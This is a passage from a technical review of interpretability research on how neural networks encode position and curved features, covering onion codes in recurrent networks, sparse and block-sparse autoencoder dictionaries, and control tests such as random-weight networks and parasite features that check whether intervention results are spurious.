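| Onion | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

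At 64 channels, removing the feedback during training raised the pair edit from 0.01 to 0.95. This control shows that DAS can find linear subspaces in a network this small when they exist, so its failure on the networks with feedback reflects a property of those networks.

### Why success does not identify an onion

The onion edit outperforms the orthogonal-matrix edit with fewer parameters. With 64 channels, the onion edit has 2,176 parameters, of which 1,920 are in its table of 30 token vectors and 256 are in its four scaling vectors. An orthogonal matrix of the same width has 2,016 free parameters, and the scores that assign its coordinates to nine positions or to none add 640, for a total of 2,656. Some parameters in both classes have no effect. For example, adding the same vector to every entry of $E$ leaves all the differences unchanged. Both classes are fitted to intervention outcomes.

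The class of onion edits fails on small networks without feedback, so it is not trivially expressive. However, it reaches 0.98 on the largest networks without feedback, which have a separate linear subspace for every position and, according to Csordás and colleagues, cannot learn an onion code. A successful onion edit therefore does not rule out separate linear subspaces, although it was supposed to.

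Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the gates. In all their networks, the gates start open and close one after another. The edit can approximate that pattern by using different decay rates for different channels. It cannot reproduce a sharp closure in one channel, but many channels together come close enough.

Two channels are enough to see how this turns an onion into a linear code. Suppose the first token contributes $x$ to both channels, while the second token contributes $0.5y$ to one and $0.1y$ to the other. The state is then

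$$(h_1, h_2) = (x + 0.5y,\ x + 0.1y)$$

and a linear map recovers both tokens, since $y = (h_1 - h_2)/0.4$ and $x = (5h_2 - h_1)/4$. Scaling each channel at its own rate has changed the direction of a token's vector from one position to the next. The proof that no direction holds the second token alone applies only when all channels share the same scale, and the onion edit doesn't require this.

The example also shows a gap in the tests on small networks. The map that separates $x$ from $y$ is linear but not orthogonal, so DAS with a rotation would miss it. Changing $y$ moves the state along (0.5, 0.1), but the coordinate for reading $y$ points along (1, −1), and a rotation has to read and write along the same direction. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, extended DAS from orthogonal to general linear maps after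 orthogonal ones had failed to align some of their counting networks. Nobody seems to have tried this on the onion networks. The probes fill most of the gap, because neither the linear probe nor the small feed-forward network is restricted to orthogonal directions, and both fail at 64 channels.

Three results together support an onion code in the small networks: the gates close gradually and together, the linear edits and ordinary probes fail although they succeed on networks of the same size without feedback, and the onion edit works. The onion edit's success would be weak evidence on its own. A stricter edit would use a single number per position, shared by all channels, so that it could not change a token's direction. It should fail on the large networks, whose positions occupy different directions.

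### A sum of vectors that linear readouts cannot separate

An onion code still adds vectors together, so in one sense it is linear. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe such codes with tensor product representations, an older proposal for how networks store structured information. Each token has a vector $f$ and each position has a vector $r$. The network multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other and adds up the resulting tables:

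$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_j f_j\, r_j^{\top}\Big) + b$$

where vec lists the entries of the table as one long vector. If the position vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can recover the token at any position. An onion code with a shared scale is the special case in which each position vector is a single number. Two single numbers are never linearly independent, which is why recovery fails.

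Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to the final states of three kinds of 256-channel recurrent network that had learned to copy or reverse lists of six tokens. The fit used activations, not intervention outcomes. When they then gave the decoder the formula's output instead of the real state, the decoder still produced the right list in 99.97% of cases. Linear probes did less well at some positions in the gated networks. Zhang and McCoy conclude that the formula can describe representations like the one Csordás and colleagues found.

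An additive model can describe an onion representation, but it can also describe a separate subspace for every position, so a good fit does not distinguish the two. The experiment shows that a token's contribution depends mainly on its identity and position and hardly on the rest of the list. The onion edit relies on this, because it adds the same vector whatever the other tokens are. The fit explained 94% of the variation in the real states. The published onion experiments lack a comparable check, because accuracy after an edit does not show whether the edited state resembles the one the network would have produced for the new list.

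Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions are needed to read features linearly from a sum of vectors. If at most $k$ features are active at once, the number grows roughly with $k^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Classical compressed sensing, which allows nonlinear decoding, needs roughly $k$. For a list of nine tokens, that means 81 dimensions versus 9. The formulas leave out constants, so they don't predict the size at which a GRU should switch codes, but they suggest why a small network that can decode step by step might use a code that isn't linearly readable.

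### A scale that decays while the direction changes

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, looked for an onion code in a network that repeats English words rather than random lists, which are an unusual thing to remember. The network is an LSTM, a gated recurrent network with a hidden state and a cell state of 128 numbers each. Earlier researchers had trained it on the 30,000 most frequent English words, written as sequences drawn from a set of 42 phonemes, and it also repeats 97% of invented words that sound like English.

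To see what each phoneme adds, Momeni and colleagues subtracted the state before the phoneme from the state after it. The size of this difference fell with position, as an onion code predicts, while in three untrained networks it stayed constant. But the direction of the difference also changed with position. For the same phoneme, it was similar at neighbouring positions and almost perpendicular at distant ones.

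That could have been an effect of context, since each update also changes what earlier phonemes left behind. The researchers therefore edited the state to replace one phoneme, for example turning "plant" into the invented word "plint", and checked whether the decoder produced the new sequence. They used the additive edit of Csordás and colleagues with several rules for the scale $s(p)$ at position $p$. The "decay" rule drops the linear term, so that every channel shrinks steadily to a baseline:

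$$s(p) = \mathrm{softplus}(g)\odot\sigma(\gamma)^p + b$$

The softplus function keeps $g$ positive, and the logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the decay rate between 0 and 1. The "spiral" rule groups the 256 numbers into 128 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to $p$, as in the plane rotations used for weekdays. It has 896 parameters, compared with 1,024 for the onion rule and 768 for decay, not counting the phoneme vectors that all three share.

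| Edit | Real word to invented word | Invented word to real word |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, one subspace per position | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| DAS, one subspace per pair | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Onion | 0.631 | 0.901 |
| Spiral | 0.723 | 0.927 |

DAS does far worse here, even though its orthogonal matrix has 32,640 free parameters. Most of the spiral's advantage over the onion comes from positions 4 and later, where a decaying scale alone leaves little difference between adjacent positions.

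The spiral and onion rules differ in two ways, because one has a rotation and the other has a linear term. To isolate the rotation, Momeni and colleagues added it to each scale separately:

| Scale | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Onion | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Both rotated classes include the unrotated ones as the case where all angles are zero, and both add the same 128 parameters. If extra freedom alone improved the score, both rows should have improved. Momeni and colleagues conclude that the network encodes position with a decaying scale and a rotation. They suspect that the onion's linear term already lets the direction drift, so adding a rotation is excessive.

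The drop from 0.65 to 0.62 deserves less weight than the rise. A larger class can fit the training data at least as well as a smaller one it contains, so the drop must come from overfitting or from an optimiser that missed the best solution. The optimiser does seem to have missed it at times. The trained spiral scored 0.72 when the phoneme vectors started from average state changes and 0.81 when they started from the LSTM's own input vectors, although the class was the same. That difference is as large as the one Momeni and colleagues attribute to the rotation.

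### What turns in the spiral edit

There is also a question of what the edit rotates. As published, it is

$$z' = z + \big(R(p)\,s(p)\big)\odot(x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}})$$

where $z$ is the state, $x_{\text{new}}$ and $x_{\text{old}}$ are phoneme vectors and $R(p)$ is the rotation. The rotation acts on the scales, before they multiply the difference between the phonemes. Take a pair of channels with scales (1, 1) and a phoneme difference of (3, 1), which has length 3.16. Turning the scales by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41), so the edit adds (0, 1.41). Turning the difference itself would have given (1.41, 2.83), which still has length 3.16.

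The edit changes the direction in which it writes a phoneme by scaling each channel, not by a true rotation. Each channel's scale rises and falls like a wave as the position advances, and may change sign. The experiment supports the claim that direction helps to mark position, but the edit cannot test whether a phoneme vector turns steadily as it shrinks.

Momeni and colleagues also tried rules without rotation, and the results support the same point. A "rank" of $r$ means that the scales at all positions are combinations of $r$ shared vectors, with free coefficients for each position. In the table, $P$ is the number of positions in the longest word. The scores come from another comparison and differ slightly from those above.

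| Rule for the scale | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 256 + $P$ | 0.635 |
| Onion | 1,024 | 0.650 |
| Decay | 768 | 0.651 |
| Linear term only | 512 | 0.658 |
| Rank 2 | 512 + 2$P$ | 0.723 |
| Spiral | 896 | 0.729 |
| Separate scale vector for every position | 256$P$ | 0.773 |
| Rank 8 | 2,048 + 8$P$ | 0.780 |

Rank 1 provides the strict test of the onion representation that the GRU experiments lacked. The phoneme vectors can absorb the one shared vector, leaving a single number per position. Rank 1 does almost as well as the full onion rule, so letting each channel decay at its own rate helped very little in this network. Rank 2 matches the spiral with fewer parameters, since no word has close to 192 phonemes. Most of the spiral's benefit may therefore come from having a second direction, regardless of the path the scales follow in it.

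The exponential term doesn't seem to matter here either, because a linear scale works as well as the onion rule. In the GRUs, by contrast, removing that term reduced accuracy from 87% to 21%. Words may be easier because the decoder has learned which sounds tend to follow each other in English and can repair an imprecise edit. Edits that produced only familiar three-phoneme sequences succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 72% overall. When both the original and the target were real words, the onion edit scored 0.994 and the spiral edit 0.996, too close for that test to distinguish the two methods.

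### Phonemes in the auditory cortex

Momeni and colleagues also looked for this pattern in people. They analysed recordings from 59 electrodes in nine epilepsy patients who were listening to short sentences. The electrodes were in the superior temporal gyrus, part of the auditory cortex. For each phoneme after the first in a word, they measured how far the pattern of activity had moved since the previous phoneme.

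These changes became smaller later in the word, with a rank correlation of −0.38 over 1,110 phonemes. Later phonemes are usually easier to predict, and predictable sounds produce weaker responses, so the researchers repeated the analysis within four levels of predictability. The changes still became smaller at all four levels, except for a rise at position 4 among the least predictable phonemes. The direction of the changes also distinguished consonants from vowels.

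This evidence is correlational, as Momeni and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not show that the brain uses magnitude to work out a phoneme's position. A response that fades after the start of each word would produce the same decline. The recordings also contain too few repetitions of each phoneme at each position to test whether the phoneme's direction changes, so they do not show whether the representation is an onion or a spiral.

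### Magnitude in transformers and state-space models

In a 2025 review, Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly. They mention a possible precedent, a transformer trained on the board game Othello that seemed to represent the board nonlinearly until other researchers found a linear description. Csordás and colleagues believe that onion codes could emerge in transformers because language models must fit a huge number of features into a comparatively small activation, but they did not test this. They also note that an onion code only suits a network that reads its list in order or in reverse, since reaching the fifth item means removing the first four.

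A transformer rarely has to store a list in one vector, because attention gives it access to the earlier tokens. Grant and colleagues compared recurrent networks and transformers on a task where the network has to produce as many tokens as it has just been shown. GRUs and LSTMs kept a running count in their state, while two-layer transformers without positional encodings recomputed the count from the whole sequence at every step.

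Transformers sometimes collect several items in one activation. Zhang and McCoy used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." and examined the activation at the full stop in three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Linear probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. They could not have done so if the items were stored in an onion code with a shared scale, so these models probably don't use one at the full stop, at least for three items.

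Some transformers might instead encode a token's position in the length of its vector. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) derives such a signal for models without positional encodings. In an untrained model, attention weights are nearly equal, so the output at position $m$ is roughly an average of $m$ unrelated vectors. Averaging shortens the result by a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$, so the output at position 100 is about a tenth as long as the one at position 1.

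Vector lengths do not reliably keep falling with position after training. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, trained small transformers on four tasks that depend on order, including addition and reversing a number. Before training, the lengths mostly fell with position. Afterwards they were often out of order, and in one example the order was reversed in the last layer. The similarity between neighbouring vectors was generally a better guide to position than their lengths. Even perfectly ordered lengths would be a simpler code than an onion, because each vector would mark only its own position rather than hold several tokens at different scales.

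Large language models can still be sensitive to the length of their activations. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) changed either the length or the direction of activations in eight middle layers of Pythia 410M, moving them the same distance each time. A small change of direction increased the model's prediction loss on ordinary text by 0.368, while an equally small change of length increased it by 0.009. But changes of length did more harm to subject-verb agreement. When activations of length 15 to 25 were moved a distance of 5, changing their length reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while changing their direction reduced it to 87.9%.

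This is surprising given Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that length carries almost no information about sentiment or toxicity, though that finding concerns a different kind of feature. The agreement test used only 200 sentence pairs, and Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models that use another form of normalisation. The damage from changing the length also does not show that length encodes anything about the subject or the verb. Showing that would require setting the length to a chosen value and getting the verb form predicted for that value.

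State-space models such as Mamba are more likely candidates, because they are recurrent and must compress their entire input into a fixed-size state. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a token's influence on Mamba's state decays exponentially with distance. This gives the most recent token the largest scale, whereas in the GRUs the first token had the largest. Such a code would suit a model that has to reverse a list. But an onion representation also requires tokens at different positions to share the same directions, and exponential decay alone does not show whether they do.

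## Multidimensional dictionary features

To fit a circle, a helix or an onion code, an experimenter has to decide in advance which feature to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by learning a dictionary of vectors from activations on ordinary text. A group of those vectors may span a feature that nobody had in mind, and the experimenter can edit the subspace they span, which does not depend on the experiment's task. But an ordinary dictionary splits a curved feature across many vectors, so someone first has to identify which vectors belong together.

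### How one circle becomes many vectors

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0$$

where the $d_i$ are dictionary vectors of length 1, $b$ is a constant, and most of the strengths $z_i$ are zero. Engels and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from a single circle. An autoencoder with two vectors had to use both of them on every point. With ten vectors, the dictionary spread out around the circle, and each point activated only a few of them.

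The sparsity penalty encourages a dictionary to use more than two vectors for a circular feature, even though two can represent every point on the circle. Suppose training penalises the sum of the strengths. For a point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1, the penalty is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 if the dictionary has only the two axes, but 1 if it also has a vector pointing straight at the point. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that with a moderate penalty of this kind and points spread evenly around the circle, adding any other vector in the plane lowers the total loss.

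Their proof doesn't cover autoencoders that fix the number of active vectors instead of penalising strengths. For those, they count how many vectors a feature needs. If only one vector may be active at a time, $N$ evenly spaced vectors miss some points on the circle by $\sin(\pi/N)$ of its radius. Keeping the error below 5% takes 63 vectors, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. In general, a feature that fills part of a $d$-dimensional subspace at distance $t$ from the origin needs at least

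$$N \ge C\,(t/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$$

vectors for an error of $\varepsilon$ when only $k < d$ of them may be active, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. Once $k$ reaches $d$, and if strengths may be negative, $d$ vectors are enough. In artificial data with 16-dimensional features, halving the number of active vectors from 64 to 32 raised the number that shared the bulk of one feature from 32 to 647. For four-dimensional features it stayed near 8.

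A bigger dictionary can therefore improve its reconstructions just by dividing a feature among more vectors, so the number of vectors is a poor guide to the number of features. The bound does not apply to a feature with only a few exact values, such as the days of the week, whose seven points never need more than seven vectors.

### Putting the pieces back together

Engels and colleagues grouped vectors by cosine similarity. For GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 vectors from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. For Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 vectors from layer 8 to its two most similar vectors, dropped links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster, which gave about 2,700 clusters.

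Vectors on opposite sides of a circle can end up in the same cluster because links form chains. If a dictionary has one vector per weekday, evenly spaced, Monday and Tuesday have a similarity of 0.62, which is enough for a link. Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90, but Tuesday and Wednesday connect them. A threshold of 0.7 would break the chain. Engels and colleagues found that the weekday cluster disappears if the threshold is too high and merges with everything else if it is too low.

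For each cluster, they then ran the autoencoder on text, set the strengths of all vectors outside the cluster to zero, and kept the reconstructions from tokens that activated at least one vector inside it. Plotting these reconstructions along their principal components shows the shape of the feature. The researchers inspected about 500 GPT-2 clusters and 2,000 Mistral clusters by eye. They found circles for days of the week and months in both models, and for years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

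### Irreducible features

A cluster that spans a plane might still hold two unrelated one-dimensional features. To rule this out, Engels and colleagues define a feature $f$ as reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of two conditions:

- The feature is separable if the parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
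- It is a mixture if, on some share of the inputs where the feature is active, $b$ is stuck at zero and only $a$ varies, while the remaining inputs form a distribution that does not overlap with this one.

An encoding that gives each dog breed its own direction is a mixture, because only one direction is active at a time.

Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so two indices measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all rotations:

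$$S(f) = \min I(a;b)$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one part tells you about the other. It is zero for a separable feature. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow flat band:

$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

Here $v$ sets the direction of the band, $c$ its position, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ its width. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M$. In an artificial example that fails this test, 64% of the points fit into one band, and the mutual information falls to about 0.37 bits at the rotation that minimizes it. In one that passes, no band holds more than 18% of the points, and the mutual information stays high at every rotation. Points spread evenly around a circle would score about 22% on the mixture index. Seven separate points would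 score at least 29%, since a line can pass through any two of them.

Engels and colleagues computed both indices for up to four planes in each of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, averaged them, and ranked the clusters by $S(1-M)$. The days cluster ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Another way of combining the indices put months at 105th. They had already picked out these three clusters by eye, so the ranks mainly test whether the indices agree with human judgement. They could not tell whether the other high-scoring clusters were features they had failed to interpret.

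Testing planes can also fail to distinguish a mixture from a circle. Suppose a model gives each weekday its own perpendicular direction. In seven dimensions this is clearly a mixture, but the seven directions project onto some plane as evenly spaced points in calendar order, and that plane would score as well as a real circle.

Most importantly, irreducibility does not show that the model uses the feature. It is a statistical property of activations, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-2's weekday cluster scores highly even though GPT-2 fails the weekday questions. The researchers preferred a statistical definition to one based on swaps because it needs no chosen set of prompts. The statistics also depend on the text. Latitude and longitude are their example of a separable feature, but towns lie on land, so a real town's latitude gives some information about its longitude. Even when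 two quantities are independent, a network could use them together, for instance to calculate the distance between two towns.

### Editing in the dictionary's plane

To test whether Mistral uses a plane from the dictionary, Engels and colleagues repeated their weekday edit in that plane. They defined the plane by the second and third principal components of the weekday cluster at layer 8, projected the activations from the 49 weekday questions into it, and fitted the circular probe there. The rest of the edit was the same as in the plane they had fitted to the questions themselves. The table gives average logit differences, where a more negative value means a more effective edit.

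| Source of the plane | Fitted and used at layer 8 | Fitted at layer 8, used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday questions | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Dictionary cluster | −2.01 | −2.32 |

Intervening on the dictionary's plane at layer 8 typically makes the target answer about 7 times as probable as the original answer. At layer 6, only the dictionary's plane still works, probably because directions fitted to 49 similar prompts pick up details of those prompts. The comparison covers only one feature in one model.

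The dictionary edit is also stricter. Unlike a probe on five components, a probe on a plane has only four free numbers, which can rotate, stretch or reflect the plane but cannot reorder the days around it, so the calendar order must already be present. People chose the cluster and the two components by looking for a circle, and the four numbers were fitted to the labels, but neither step used intervention outcomes.

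### Do other curved features survive in a dictionary?

Weekdays might be an unusually easy case. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied nine features in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including colours, temperatures, ages, years and weekdays. They trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 vectors, and kept the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variation in activations.

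They distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of vectors spans the whole feature and reconstructs every point on it. In shattering, different vectors cover different stretches of the curve with little overlap. In dilution, many overlapping vectors cover each stretch, and no small group covers the whole curve.

One test for distinguishing capture from dilution adds vectors to a group one at a time, each time choosing the one that explains the most of what remains, and measures how well the group reconstructs the feature. A captured feature would need only as many vectors as it has dimensions. In Llama, the reconstructions kept improving well beyond that point, which indicated dilution. When the feature represented calendar years, most autoencoders had some vectors that responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.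 Such a dictionary preserves the feature's geometry, but it can't be seen from any single vector.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's output. They divided each feature's range into five to ten bins and averaged the activations in each bin. They then moved a prompt's activation in straight steps from one average to the next, within the principal components that explained 90% of the variance. The probabilities of relevant words, such as those from "freezing" to "burning" for temperature, changed smoothly. Because these edits used no dictionary vectors, they are evidence that the model uses the principal components, but not that it uses the groups in the dictionary. Like the spline edits, they provide little evidence about the curve between the averages.

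The same study found that cosine similarity is a poor way to regroup vectors. The researchers took the three most important vectors for each of three features, colours, weekdays and temperature, and tried to sort the nine vectors using five measures. Cosine similarity failed. The conditional probability that two vectors are active together worked well, and so did an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

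$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if vector $i$ is active and −1 if not, and $h_i$ reflects how often it is active. After accounting for all the other vectors, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if vectors $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture gives positive couplings within a group, shattering gives negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. A strong coupling of either sign therefore suggests that two vectors belong to the same feature.

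This test put cosine similarity at a disadvantage because three vectors spread evenly around a circle have pairwise similarities of −0.5, with no vectors between them to form a chain. The objection still holds in general, since vectors that span a feature can be perpendicular. Applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered features for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call regrouping a workaround and would prefer dictionaries that do not split features.

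### Dictionaries made of blocks

Several groups built such dictionaries in 2026. Instead of single vectors, the dictionary consists of blocks, each a matrix $D_g$ whose few columns span a small subspace:

$$h \approx \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g$$

The set $S$ usually contains the $k$ blocks whose coordinates $z_g$ have the largest norms. Sparsity limits the number of active blocks but not the values inside a block, so adding vectors between the axes doesn't help. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) interpret the norm of $z_g$ as how strongly the feature is present and its direction as the feature's value. The individual axes have no meaning, because rotating them gives an equally good block.

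Fel and colleagues worked with vision models. On artificial sums of known shapes, a single block recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in a shape, compared with 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. Because reconstruction always improves as blocks grow, the researchers compared block sizes by counting the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Blocks of two to four dimensions needed the fewest. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used about three on average. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one block represented the orientation of curves, which earlier researchers had found spread across many neurons.

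They suspect that blocks would suit language less well. Dalili and Mahdavi tested blocks on GPT-2, using 4,096 blocks of six vectors each, with 20 blocks active at each token. To see whether a block keeps a feature together, they used the single block that best detected a category to predict which weekday, month or country a text mentioned. The predictions were right 86% of the time, compared with 69% using up to six vectors from the best ordinary dictionary. In Mistral, one block held all twelve months in a ring in calendar order. Blocks reconstructed activations slightly less well than ordinary dictionaries, and short descriptions of blocks predicted less accurately when they would be active. One GPT-2 block responded to days, months, years and seasons, so a block does not always hold just one feature.

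A single feature can also be split across blocks. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained block dictionaries on sums of 128 artificial features, half of them curved. Blocks recovered 77% of the variation in a feature on average, against 36% for single vectors. However, some curved features split across two nearly perpendicular blocks, and which ones split varied with the random seed. A rule that stops similar blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%.

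### Editing a block

To change a feature's value, the experimenter moves the block's coordinates from $z_g$ to $z'$ and leaves everything else alone:

$$h' = h + D_g(z' - z_g)$$

The new coordinates can come from another run or from the average for the target value. Adding the difference, instead of feeding the model the whole reconstruction, preserves whatever the dictionary did not reconstruct.

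Editing single vectors is more awkward. Suppose an ordinary dictionary has one vector per day of the week, evenly spaced on a circle, and a researcher tries to turn Monday into Thursday by adding the Thursday vector at full strength. Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43), so the result is (0.10, 0.43), a weak activation pointing halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The researcher also has to remove Monday, which in a diluted dictionary means finding every vector that contributes to it and choosing a new strength for each.

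Dalili and Mahdavi edited Mistral's layer 8 activations using the groups that best distinguished month and weekday names from other words. They either removed the activation's component in a group's subspace or added a vector within that subspace, then measured the total probability of month or weekday names as the next word.

| Edit | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| None, where a name was likely | 86.1% | 90.0% |
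| Component removed | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| None, where a name was unlikely | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Vector added | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| Vector added at double strength | 78.7% | 80.1% |

Removing other groups or random directions hardly changed the probabilities. Adding vectors from other groups, or random vectors of the same length, never raised them above 8.3% for months or 12.0% for weekdays. The effect is therefore specific to the group, but these edits only test whether the group signals that some month is coming, which a single direction could do. Swapping January's coordinates for June's and checking for answers that follow from June would test whether the model uses the ring.

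Fel and colleagues varied the value within a block. They trained a dictionary on SDXL, an image generator, and moved a "pretzel" block through positions that occur in normal runs. The images changed with the position, but the researchers present them as examples, without scores. Splitting a feature across blocks also limits the effect of editing a single block. Jerpelea and Ananthram had to remove quite a few blocks together from real vision models before the effect on a chosen feature became visible.

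### What restricts the edit, and how it becomes trivial

In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 dictionary, an edit to one group can change only six numbers, and training fixed the group's subspace without reference to the experiment. The limit on active groups also restricts edits. Specifying which 20 of the 4,096 groups are active takes about 179 bits, whereas specifying 120 of the same 24,576 vectors without grouping takes about 1,089, so an ordinary dictionary offers far more combinations for building an edit.

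Using larger blocks weakens this restriction, and so does editing many small blocks together. Copying a block as wide as the activation is the same as patching the whole activation. The 20 active groups in GPT-2 preserve nearly all of the model's ability to predict the next word, so swapping all of them swaps almost everything the model uses. Reports on block edits should therefore give both the number and size of the blocks changed.

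Choosing a cluster by the effect of editing it also fits the edit to intervention outcomes. The 1,000 GPT-2 clusters offer up to 4,000 planes. If a useless plane passes a test 1% of the time, about 40 will pass by chance. Retraining the dictionary until an edit works has the same problem. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's experiment, each feature fit into a single block for at least one of ten random seeds. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the dictionary and the cluster from activations alone, as Engels and colleagues did with their weekday plane.

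Even an intervention confined to a fixed, two-dimensional block can appear to support a wrong algorithm if the rule for choosing the new point is arbitrary. Suppose that, for every duration, the weekday plane contains a point that produces each of the seven answers. An experimenter who may pick a different point for every pair of base and source questions can then reproduce the predictions of any algorithm, right or wrong, on all 2,401 pairs by looking up the point that gives the required answer. This is the lookup table from the network with four inputs, confined to a plane. Requiring one rule for all pairs, such as copying the source's coordinates or turning every activation by the same angle, prevents the experimenter from choosing each point separately.

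## Tests that show whether the class or the network did the work

Fixing the plane, the circle and the rule for choosing a new point makes a spurious success less likely but does not rule it out. An experimenter can test whether a success came from the network or from the class of edits by repeating the experiment in situations where it should fail. It makes sense to start with checks that can discredit a whole class before examining individual edited activations.

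### A network with random weights

The experimenter first runs the whole procedure, including training the intervention, on a copy of the network with random weights. This copy has learned nothing, so any success comes from the class of interventions. The RevNet maps of Sutter and colleagues succeeded on untrained language models, and on the largest one they failed only when the test sentences contained new names.

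This check, which an edit passes by failing on an untrained model, matters most for classes fitted to intervention outcomes. A circle edit fitted to activations alone would almost certainly pass, because no activation written at "Monday" would make an untrained model reliably answer "Saturday".

Even for distributed alignment search (DAS), succeeding on a trained network and failing on a random one is not enough to show that the trained network uses the proposed feature. Training gives a network directions that reliably change its output, such as one that makes the next verb plural. A flexible map can exploit those directions, and a random network has nothing comparable.

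### A wrong algorithm

The experimenter then returns to the trained network and tries to fit an algorithm that the network almost certainly does not run. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues used the false rule that English verbs are singular after a masculine subject ("The man next to the counter is") and plural after a feminine one ("The woman next to the counter are"). They found linear edits that made Pythia 1B appear to follow this rule.

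Such an edit connects two unrelated directions. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and no later layer uses it. A second coordinate controls the verb, which is singular below −0.5 and plural above 0.5. All the test sentences have singular subjects, so "man" is at (−1, −1) and "woman" at (1, −1). Swapping one coordinate under any invertible linear map has the form

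$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r \cdot w = 1$$

where the edit reads the difference between source and base along $r$ and writes it along $w$. Let $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Copying from "woman" to "man" moves the activation from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the verb becomes plural. The opposite copy moves (1, −1) to (−1, −3), and the verb stays singular. Both results match the false rule, although gender never affects the verb in a normal run. The paper calls this a parasite feature, built from a discriminative direction that separates the inputs and a steering direction that changes the output.

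A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. With $r = w = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the copy moves "man" only to (0, 0), which is not far enough to make the verb plural. If the gender coordinate were −3 or 3, the copy would reach (0, 2) and the verb would become plural. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can find parasites when the inputs are far enough apart along the discriminative direction. General linear maps can amplify a small difference, so they can find parasites whenever inputs of the same kind lie close together.

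The paper's experiments used a rotation followed by an invertible two-by-two matrix, and swapped one coordinate. Because $r$ and $w$ always lie in some plane, this class contains every one-coordinate edit that any invertible linear map could make, although the paper describes it as only marginally more expressive than rotations. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 8,190 parameters that affect the edit, twice the 4,095 for rotations. Plain rotations can also impose a rule. In GPT-2 Medium, they imposed the gender rule about as well as the larger class did, raising the odds of the verb the rule predicts roughly twelvefold.

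The class that fitted the false rule about verbs also fitted a more plausible variable, the carry in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers 27 + 64 with 91. Copying in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81, and the edit did this reliably where rotations had failed. Sutter and colleagues then trained the same class on rules in which the carry changes the answer by $n$ instead of 10. It fitted every $n$ from 1 to 9 with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. None of those quantities is useful for addition, so the success with 10 is not good evidence that Llama computes the carry this way.

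The paper offers two more tests. The first writes points from all over the learned plane into the activation and maps the outputs. For the carry and the gender rule, the prompts separated along one diagonal while the output changed along the other. For real subject-verb agreement, each prompt already lay in the region that produces its own verb. The second test deletes the plane. This lowered Llama's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1% on average. Models can compensate for a deletion, so the small drop suggests but does not prove that Llama makes little use of the plane.

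The paper does not identify a class of maps that avoids parasites. It also notes that finding a parasite does not show that the real variable is absent, since the model might encode it nonlinearly.

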